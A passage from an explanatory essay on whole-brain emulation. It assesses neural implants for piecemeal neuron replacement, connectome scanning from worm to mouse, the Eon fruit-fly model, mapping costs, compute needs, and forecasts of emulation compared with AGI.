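| Remove the part and connect the device permanently | Surgical removal of tissue | No device can form lasting links with thousands of chosen synapses |
| Keep learning | A chip that learned one blink reflex in rats | No |

Researchers have made progress on the imitation step in animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) tentatively concludes that two to three hours of recording should be enough to model a neuron in the visual areas of a mouse or macaque, if the model can take most of its structure from recordings of other animals. Neurons in higher brain areas may require longer recordings. But these models predict a neuron's response from the image the animal sees, whereas a substitute has to work from the spikes and chemicals that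 reach the cell.

Chalmers's idea of leaving the receptors and outlets in place also has a biological problem, because a neuron's cell body makes most of the proteins that the rest of the cell needs. An axon cut off from its cell body usually breaks down within days or weeks, so the robot would have to keep the leftover pieces alive or replace them too. Even if a few robots could do all the surgery, every neuron would need a permanent device to link those pieces to the computer.

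The cortex gets its blood from arteries on the surface of the brain, which send branches down into the tissue. If Moravec's surgeon removed the top layer first, the surgeon would have to keep those branches open, and running through the new hardware, until no living tissue below needed them.

### The best implants of 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to the hand of Moravec's surgeon is probably BISC, a chip that its developers describe in *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025). It is 12 millimetres square and less than 0.05 millimetres thick, and lies on the brain's surface, under a membrane called the dura. It can record from only 1,024 of its 65,536 electrodes at a time because its radio link can't carry more data. Tech Briefs' *A Wireless, Ultra-Thin Brain–Computer Interface for Restoring Function* reports that it can also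 stimulate the brain through more than 16,000 electrodes, although the published animal tests concentrated on recording.

The BISC chip recorded reliably for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys. When the team examined a pig's brain after five weeks, two stains showed no noticeable damage directly beneath the chip. A third showed a mild reaction by the brain's immune cells, and the team found a small injury near the edge, probably from the insertion. The team also replaced a chip in a monkey in under ten minutes, which is encouraging if parts wear out. But electrodes on the brain's surface mostly pick up signals averaged over many neurons, so BISC is far from recording each cell's activity.

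Electrodes that penetrate the tissue can pick out individual neurons but do more harm. He and colleagues warn that implanting many of them can cause long-lasting inflammation and scarring. This matters even if the surgeon plans to remove the tissue, because the device would be learning from cells it was injuring and could end up accurately copying a damaged neuron.

Some penetrating electrodes last much longer than BISC has so far. The Simons Foundation (2021) described a researcher recording from some mice for more than 300 days with Neuropixels 2.0, a probe that records hundreds of neurons at once. In an October 2026 press release, the company Paradromics (2026) announced over four years of stable recordings in two sheep from electrodes like those in its Connexus implant. The first person to receive a long-term Connexus implant got it only in 2026, and Paradromics plans to follow her for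 six years.

Neuralink uses flexible threads, but in its first patient, threads pulled back. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own announcements, reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made changes.

Controlling one chosen neuron is harder than recording from it, because an electrode's pulses also reach neighbouring neurons. Researchers can activate single neurons in mice with light, as in Ribeiro's experiments, but only after genetically modifying the cells to respond to it.

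### How many doublings?

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) gives their figure as 7.4 years, plus or minus 0.4. If the trend continued from N neurons with a doubling time of T years, the time needed to reach all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be

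years = T × log₂(86 billion/N)

Starting from BISC's 1,024 channels, this takes about 26 doublings, or 195 years. With a doubling time of two years it takes 53.

Better figures are available for both numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and that calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, reaches about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* updated the trend with newer studies and found doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. The earlier guess for electrodes, in xcorr's 2021 blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, was 3.5 years. The table uses 5,000 for "several thousand."

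| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings | Years to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 channels | 7.4 years | 26.3 | 195 |
| 1,024 channels | 2 years | 26.3 | 53 |
| 5,000 neurons, electrodes | 5.2 years | 24.0 | 125 |
| 5,000 neurons, electrodes | 3.5 years | 24.0 | 84 |
| 1 million neurons, imaging | 1.6 years | 16.4 | 26 |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with ten times as many neurons would save only 3.3 doublings, or 17 years at the 5.2-year rate. Including the glia, which are about as numerous as neurons, would add one doubling.

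For in-place replacement, 125 years is the most relevant of these figures. The 26 years for imaging is misleading, because the method needs modified neurons and a clear view of them, and tissue scatters light. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) notes that imaging more neurons means sacrificing timing, signal quality or depth. For example, *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) put optical microscopy at about 100,000 neurons on a timescale of 1.25 seconds, during which a busy neuron can fire dozens of spikes. Microscopes have improved since then, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Neither trend is guaranteed to continue.

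Even 86 billion recording channels would not be enough to replace the brain's 86 billion neurons. Each channel records voltage, which may include spikes from several neurons or from none. Even a channel that follows one neuron perfectly records only its output. A substitute for that neuron would also need the thousand or so inputs that led to each spike, a way to reach the neuron's targets, and a rule for learning.

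The extrapolation overstates the requirement in one respect, though, because piecemeal replacement doesn't require recording the whole brain at once. Suppose surgeons had ten years and worked around the clock. If three hours of recording were enough for each batch of neurons, a batch would have to contain about 3 million neurons. Getting there from 5,000 would take about nine doublings, or 48 years at one doubling every 5.2 years. If each batch needed a month, so that the device could record some learning, it would have to contain about 700 million neurons, and the wait would be 89 years.

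### Heat, space and wear

A data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain, but hardware inside a skull can't. The BISC implant uses just under 64 milliwatts, which keeps it within a guideline of half a milliwatt per square millimetre for neural implants. Each of its 1,024 channels uses about 62 microwatts. At 62 microwatts each, one channel for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would use 5.4 megawatts in total, while the brain normally uses about 17 watts. To stay within 17 watts, each neuron's device would have to run on 0.2 billionths of a watt, about 1/300,000 of what a BISC channel uses.

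Space is a smaller problem. Each chip has a volume of 7.2 cubic millimetres, so enough chips for 86 billion channels would fill about 600 litres, the volume of about 500 brains. These estimates are crude. A larger system could share some of its circuits, which would lower them, but they leave out whatever is needed to imitate neurons, because BISC only records and stimulates.

Chalmers's radio link would move most of that work outside the head, but the signals would still have to leave it. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. If each neuron fired once a second on average, reporting every spike would take about 3.2 trillion bits a second, roughly 30,000 times the capacity of BISC's link. Sending the computer's signals back to the brain would take a similar capacity.

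Devices also fail. If they lasted 50 years on average and failed at a steady rate, a fully replaced brain would lose about 4.7 million of them a day. The patient might not notice the first day's losses, but without repairs, 2% of the devices would fail every year.

### Smaller, wireless or alive

The engineer Daniel Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without *nanoscale neural probes*, devices small enough to measure what happens inside cells and synapses. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at this scale, and counts around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators. Electron microscopes can show structures this small only in dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and the finest electrodes can follow only a few cells. He concludes that large numbers of nanoscale probes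 in a living brain are the only foreseeable way to get this information, though he describes the probes as "yet to be developed". His argument is a good reason to want such probes, but it doesn't show that anyone can build them. Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote a detailed plan for emulation in 2008, thought that scans of preserved brains and laboratory experiments could be enough.

Wireless devices exist at larger sizes. In 2016 a team at Berkeley put millimetre-scale "neural dust" into rats and powered it with ultrasound, but it recorded from a nerve and a muscle, not the brain. In 2021 researchers at Brown University placed 48 chips, each about the size of a grain of salt, on the surface of a rat's brain. A Cornell group reported in 2025 that a device about 0.3 millimetres long had recorded from mice for more than a year. Its length is still at least ten times the width of a typical neuron's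 cell body, and a surgeon would need a way to put billions of these devices in the right places.

Devices can reach the brain through blood vessels without cutting through brain tissue. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh of electrodes that doctors thread into a large vein near the motor cortex. It recorded for months in sheep before doctors tried it in people, but from a vein it picks up the combined activity of many neurons. In 2025 a group at MIT attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, as intended, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons but didn't target particular cells. Capillaries run close to almost every neuron, but they are so narrow that a device lodged in one could block the blood the neuron depends on.

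A third group of designs uses living neurons as the interface. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* describes a device that puts neurons into the electronics instead of electronics into the brain. The neurons grow into the patient's tissue and form real synapses, and the device uses light to make them fire. Mynet's *Beyne 'çip' değil 'nöron' yerleştirilecek* reports that the company published a study in 2024 showing that it could safely implant the device in mice and use it to stimulate their brains. The first human test will use a sensor with 520 electrodes and no neurons, and the surgeon advising on it considers a 2027 start optimistic. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that Neuralink has a patent on grown neurons that lie on the cortex and connect with it, but a patent doesn't show that the device works.

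Biohybrid implants are the most promising way to deliver outputs, because a living, grown neuron already releases the right kinds of chemicals, can connect to thousands of cells, and has its own cell body to keep its axon alive. But engineers can't yet make it connect to exactly the cells that the old neuron reached. The grown neurons would also need food and oxygen, so the brain would be fully artificial only after a surgeon had replaced them as well.

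### Whole regions or single neurons

Chalmers notes that surgeons could instead replace entire brain areas. If each device replaced a cubic centimetre, a brain would need about 1,200 of them rather than 86 billion. On average, each would have to do the work of about 70 million neurons.

Replacing the brain in larger parts requires far fewer connections between hardware and living tissue than replacing it neuron by neuron. Suppose a surgeon replaced single neurons at random until a share p of them was artificial. A synapse would need an interface if exactly one of the two neurons it connects was artificial, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). At the halfway point this is 50%, or about 43 trillion synapses if each neuron has a thousand. Replacing neighbouring neurons together avoids most of these interfaces.

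A surgeon could reduce the number further by cutting where the brain's wiring has the fewest fibres. The auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres and the optic nerve about a million. If stimulation improved as fast as recording, with channel counts doubling every 5.2 years, an interface with one channel for every fibre of the optic nerve would be about 40 years away. Cuts deeper in the brain would cross more fibres, and signals there travel in both directions. The corpus callosum, the main bundle between the two hemispheres, contains about 200 million axons, and an interface with a channel for each would be about 80 years away on the same trend.

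The corpus callosum might still be the best place to pause during a replacement that took many years. A device there could treat each axon as a single wire, however many synapses it has at its far end. But the axons that came from the replaced hemisphere would die, so the device would need new ones, perhaps from lab-grown neurons, to carry its signals into the living half. The patient would then depend on this connection between device and tissue, and on smaller ones deeper in the brain, until the surgeon finished replacing the second hemisphere.

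## How close is emulation by scanning a brain?

Nobody has yet built an emulation that behaves like the animal it came from, even for a worm with 300 neurons. The fruit fly is the most advanced case. Researchers have mapped its whole brain and used the map to build a model that correctly predicts parts of how a fly feeds and grooms itself. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons, and the largest piece mapped in detail is about 0.25% of it.

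Most researchers who aim at emulation plan to scan a preserved brain rather than replace a living one, mainly because preserved tissue is much easier to work with. It doesn't move or overheat, and a microscope can spend years imaging it. In a living mouse, scattered light limits imaging of individual cells to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain is difficult but doesn't face the kind of fundamental limit that recording all its neurons seems to face. Scanning also avoids having to send signals back into thousands of chosen synapses. But it destroys the brain, so researchers have to measure beforehand how the tissue behaves or infer it from other animals.

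### Three steps and a minimum standard

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three steps:

1. *Record activity.* Researchers measure what neurons do in a living animal, and ideally activate or silence some of them to see how the others respond.
2. *Map structure.* They preserve the brain, cut or swell it, image it finely enough to see synapses, and trace every neuron. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.
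3. *Build and test a model.* They turn the map into a program, use the recordings to set whatever the map leaves open, and compare the program with recordings it hasn't seen. They can also give it a simulated body and see how it behaves.

They also propose a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The clearest version is on the report's website, where Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, require the model to:

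- include approximately all the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the connections, down to individual synapses;
- represent different types of cell;
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a single unit without branches;
- run on the timescale of spikes.

The website counts a model as whole-brain if it has 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the report requires 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the standard may still be inaccurate, because the standard doesn't specify how well the model has to match the animal.

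Learning isn't on the list, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation without being able to form memories. Such a model wouldn't be functionally equivalent to the brain. A minimal emulation of a human would probably not be an AGI either, since a person who couldn't learn anything new couldn't do most jobs.

### From worm to human

The table gives the position in September 2025, except that the fly's row includes maps published in 2026.

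| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | 136 neurons and a body that crawls towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, including the nerve cord | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
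| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre out of about 450 | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre out of more than a million | Human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Researchers still lack much of the data needed to emulate even the worm C. elegans, whose wiring has been public since 1986. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. But a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and researchers have measured this directly for only a few of the worm's cells. The best recordings of neural activity cover about half of its neurons.

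In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Activity often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside synapses. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. The most complete model, BAAIWorm, uses an optimisation procedure to find connection strengths that reproduce recorded activity, and its simulated body moves in a realistic zigzag.

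Another group ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or about 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The larval zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of its brain. In one dataset they recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, though only about once a second, which is far too slow to detect spikes. They are also mapping the same fish's wiring. Very few datasets have both activity and wiring from one animal, and without them it is hard to learn how wiring determines activity. In a promising early result, Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons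 in one fish's brainstem, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

A consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of just over 1,700 of the block's roughly 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

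The human sample came from an epilepsy operation. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release contained 104 proofread cells. At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

Computers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's authors, describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion neurons. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation mainly tested the computer rather than ideas about the brain.

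### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly model is the strongest evidence that a wiring map can be useful by itself. Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, using a map of an adult female's brain called FlyWire. The model has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", which means that it adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron A to neuron B is

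strength = ±1 × (number of synapses from A to B) × W

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. A map made with an electron microscope doesn't label neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, so the team relied on software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images.

W is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it is the only number the team had to fit. They chose a value that made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. The values for the other electrical properties came from earlier research.

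The team then activated the model's taste neurons, or its neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded. They checked the predictions in real flies by imaging neurons, silencing them, and switching them on with light. The predictions were right in 91% of 164 cases. The model also led to the discovery that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e neurons inhibits feeding. In a companion study, it helped to identify two ways in which a walking fly stops.

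This crude model does remarkably well, but the 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases simple guessing would have got right. The tests also concentrated on two well-studied reflexes, one of which the team had used to set W. In both, signals travel from known sensory neurons to known output neurons, so the wiring should be especially informative. Behaviour that depends on a fly's mood or memory would be much harder to predict, because the model can't represent either.

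The model's neurons also don't fire unless someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model leaves out gap junctions, through which some neurons exchange current directly, treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals, and doesn't change with experience.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected this model to a simulated body. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and starts to eat. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's claim that this was the first time a complete brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a body.

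Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as a combination of existing brain and body models, in enough detail to distinguish what the wiring did from what people added.

| Part of the system | What the wiring determined | What people chose or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Taste and touch | Which brain neurons respond once a sensory neuron fires | Which sensory neurons each virtual event activates, and how strongly |
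| Vision | The connections in a separate model of the motion-detecting pathway | That model's other settings, trained for its task |
| Turning, walking, grooming and eating | When a few selected output neurons fire | Which neurons to use, and how much each one affects the body |
| Leg movements | Nothing | Controllers trained to imitate a walking fly |

The visual system barely affects what the simulated fly does, and Eon calls that system's activity somewhat "decorative". The simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and work in groups. Eon uses a handful of them as controls, and compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

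The comparison is fair, but it also shows why the video is weak evidence. The trained controllers already know how to walk, so the fly would look lifelike even if a much simpler program were steering it. A good test would be to scramble the brain's connections, keep everything else the same, and see whether the fly still reaches the banana. Eon's account doesn't include a test like this.

Andregg also gives the fly "91% behavior accuracy". This appears to be the result for Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, and there it meant the share of 164 predictions that were correct. The technical account contains no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. Andregg takes the result as a sign of how much the wiring captures by itself, while his colleagues warn that it doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. The colleagues' reading is the better one.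 (Philip Shiu works on the Eon fly, owns shares in the company and co-wrote the 2025 report, so the report isn't an independent judge of his model.)

It is doubtful whether Shiu's model of the fly brain even counts as an emulation. It includes 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the brain's total, which meets the report's threshold but not the website's. It also represents cell types very crudely, distinguishing neurons mainly by whether they excite or inhibit others.

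Newer maps could replace some of the handmade parts. FlyWire covers only the brain, but much of the control of the legs is in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that distributed local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, so leaving them out of Eon's model is a more serious omission. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which they called the largest brain map to date. A model built from either map could drive the legs through the fly's own circuits and would need much less help from trained controllers.

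### The price of a mouse

The mouse is the obvious next step after insects and fish, and the cost of mapping its brain depends mostly on proofreading. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical charity the Wellcome Trust, estimates that imaging the whole brain would keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that the whole project could last up to 17 years. Proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

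Asimov Press now gives about $100 million and five years, roughly a hundredth of the price. Three techniques account for most of the change:

- *Expansion microscopy* soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can see details that used to need an electron microscope. It also preserves molecular labels, which electron microscopy mostly can't show.
- *Protein barcodes* make each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins, which show up as colours. If software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination further along.
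- *Better tracing software*, such as Google's PATHFINDER, makes fewer mistakes for people to correct.

The barcodes come from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) sets out the organisation's plan and adapts Wellcome's costs. The last column of the table shows the costs if the savings Payne expects are achieved and proofreading becomes a hundred times cheaper.

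| Stage | Wellcome's estimate | With E11 Bio's expected savings |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $70–210 million |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | $108–320 million |

Reaching the $100 million figure requires every stage to improve. If proofreading cost nothing and the other stages stayed the same, the map would still cost $1.1 billion. If the other stages improved as much as E11 Bio hopes, proofreading would still have to become more than a hundred times cheaper. Keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so Payne plans to compress them as they arrive.

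The barcodes also have to distinguish many more neurons. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so about 270 of them would share each combination on average. Giving 99% of neurons a unique combination would require about 100 times as many combinations as neurons, which takes 33 proteins. Fewer might be enough in practice, because two neurons with the same barcode can be confused only where their branches come close together.

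E11 Bio first demonstrated its method on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, where it made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did. Payne aims to increase the volume tenfold every year. At that rate, the method would reach a whole mouse brain, about 45,000 times the volume, just under five years after the demonstration, but only if there were no serious setbacks.

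The cost can also be estimated from the speed of proofreading with PATHFINDER, which Asimov Press reports as about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 6.7 million hours. If these are hours of human work, they come to about 3,300 person-years, a thirtieth of Wellcome's figure. At the wages Wellcome's estimate implies, that would still cost at least $230 million.

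A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. If mapping costs rose in proportion to volume, and a mouse brain cost $100 million to map, a human brain would cost $300 billion.

### What the wiring doesn't tell you

Even with a complete map of a brain's connections, researchers would still have many properties to measure. Two synapses of the same size can have different effects if the receiving cells have different receptors. The map also doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds, which ion channels it has, or how its connections change with experience. Researchers don't yet know whether an emulation needs the chemistry behind these properties or just some numbers that summarise it.

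Recordings of normal activity are of limited help, because different settings can produce the same activity. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is the strength of its input multiplied by its excitability. A strength of 2 and an excitability of 3 give a rate of 6, and so do a strength of 3 and an excitability of 2. No amount of passive recording can distinguish these two neurons. But if a drug raises the excitability of both by 1, the first neuron's rate rises to 8 and the second's to 9. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments in which researchers deliberately disturb neurons.

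The wiring makes such experiments more manageable. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of those pairs are connected by a synapse. If neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, as Pospisil and colleagues suggest, only about 2 million pairs need testing. Randi's results suggest that this assumption may fail, at least in worms.

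Researchers can also estimate missing parameters if they know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathway and trained the model's remaining parameters until it could detect movement in film clips. Its neurons then reproduced known properties of the real ones, although the team hadn't trained it to do so. The model did much worse when they gave it incorrect wiring or the wrong signs for its connections. Eon used this model for vision. The method is hard to extend to association cortex, which has no single task to train on.

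Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the general rules that connect structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply them to mammalian brains where they can measure only structure. The plan is sensible, and perhaps the only one available. But most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes, so rules learned from it may not apply to a mouse. Researchers could at least check the rules on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex for which they have both structural and functional data.

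### How much computing power?

How close emulation is depends almost entirely on how much detail it includes. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the operations per second needed to run a human brain at normal speed at several levels of detail. The last column shows how long El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, would take to simulate one second of brain activity if it could use its full speed of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

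| What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | About half a second |
| Electrical activity along each branch | 10²² | 1.5 hours |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 64 days |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 1.8 years |
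| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 18 years |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 18,000 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | Over 10 million times the age of the universe |

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain span 28 powers of ten, depending on the level of detail. A computer just fast enough to emulate the spikes of neurons in real time would be 10,000 times too slow for the next, more detailed level. At that level, the supercomputer El Capitan would take about five years to emulate an eight-hour working day.

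More recent figures for the levels that need less computation also vary. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether it is modelled as a point or as five compartments. For 86 billion neurons, this comes to between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷. On the website, however, they give about 10¹⁹ for a human brain, at least 30 times as much. Their figures for the mouse differ by a similar factor.

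In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to perform the brain's tasks by any method. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. His estimate is relevant to AGI in general, but an emulation could need much more computing power because it has to perform the tasks the way the brain does.

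Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store the emulation and pass signals between neurons. According to the website, emulating a human brain requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That would take about 3,500 to 10,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, the capacity of one of the largest AI chips in 2025. AI companies already run much larger clusters. But each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, which may be on different chips, and moving those signals takes time. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 chips and still ran 120 times slower than a real brain, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity.

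If simulating spikes and simple neurons is enough, existing computers are within a factor of perhaps a hundred of what an emulation needs, and the lack of a brain map and accompanying data is a much bigger obstacle. If the emulation has to track proteins, no planned computer would be fast enough.

### A scanned part in a living brain

Scanning and piecemeal replacement both need working models of the brain's parts, so progress on one would help the other. A wiring map would help engineers model a region they wanted to replace. Emulating a brain from a scan also requires recordings of living tissue, which come from the same sorts of electrodes that a prosthesis uses.

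Using a scanned model as a prosthesis would also be an unusually demanding test of the model. Researchers could record from a small region of a mouse's brain for some months, remove and scan the tissue, build a model from the scan and the recordings, and connect it to the same mouse in place of the missing tissue. Switching the model on and off, as Hébert proposed for grafts, would show whether the scan had captured enough to do part of the region's job. The scan would also include any traces that the mouse's memories had left in the wiring, which a device fitted to recordings of one task is likely to miss.

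The scan would have to be quick, because mice live for only two or three years. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used expansion microscopy to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about nine months to image a cubic millimetre, and ten would take about a month. Tracing and proofreading would take more time, and building the interface would involve all the difficulties of connecting hardware to living cells.

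Researchers can try a version of piecemeal replacement in software today. Once a whole-brain model of a fly works, they can replace one region's model with one built by a different method and see whether the fly still behaves normally. Before anyone tries this in an animal, the test would show how accurate each part has to be. But it wouldn't show whether a part could run fast enough to work with living tissue. A scanned emulation can run a hundred times too slowly and still be useful for research, because all its parts slow down together, but a prosthesis has to respond within milliseconds.

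## Would this route produce digital minds before other kinds of AI?

This route probably would not produce the first digital mind, if a digital mind means an AGI that runs on computing hardware. Most forecasts that give a date put the first human emulation in the second half of this century or later, while the middle estimates for AGI by any method are 2050 or earlier. Emulation is likely to come first only if machine learning stalls for decades or governments stop it.

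The answer could be different if a digital mind has to be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on a brain's organisation, and that other AI systems lack it, could expect the first conscious digital mind to be an emulation, even if AGI had already existed for fifty years. The forecasts are about an emulation's abilities and don't address whether it would have experiences.

### Dates for a human emulation

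The most explicit forecast comes from a co-author of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, a program drew random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the future price of computing, a project's computing budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), and the time researchers take to scan a brain and to turn the scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

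arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Emulation arrives in 80% of the scenarios, and in the other 20% computers never become good enough. Among the scenarios where it arrives, the median date is 2064, and only 2.4% have it before 2040. Across all the scenarios, the median date is in the early 2070s.

The result depends heavily on the curve for computing prices. With an older set of price data, the median is 2059, but 51% of futures never produce an emulation. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model makes prices approach a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a plain exponential curve, which has no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg describes the model's inputs as his own guesses.

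For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in autumn 2024. They defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from it. The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Only 12.1% of the invited memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The answer options also jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the 2125 figure is imprecise.

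*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. They were asked to assume that technology had advanced as far as it ever would, so their estimate does not indicate when this might happen. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose this field are also likely to be optimistic about it.

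Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives much earlier dates in his essay for Asimov Press. He expects an accurate model of a fly or a small fish within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

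Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, gave the boldest timeline. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, after a scan that would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain, and MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect that to take another 10 to 15 years.

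A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, broadly accepts Schons's dates. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would arrive after AGI.

| Forecast | Who made it | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
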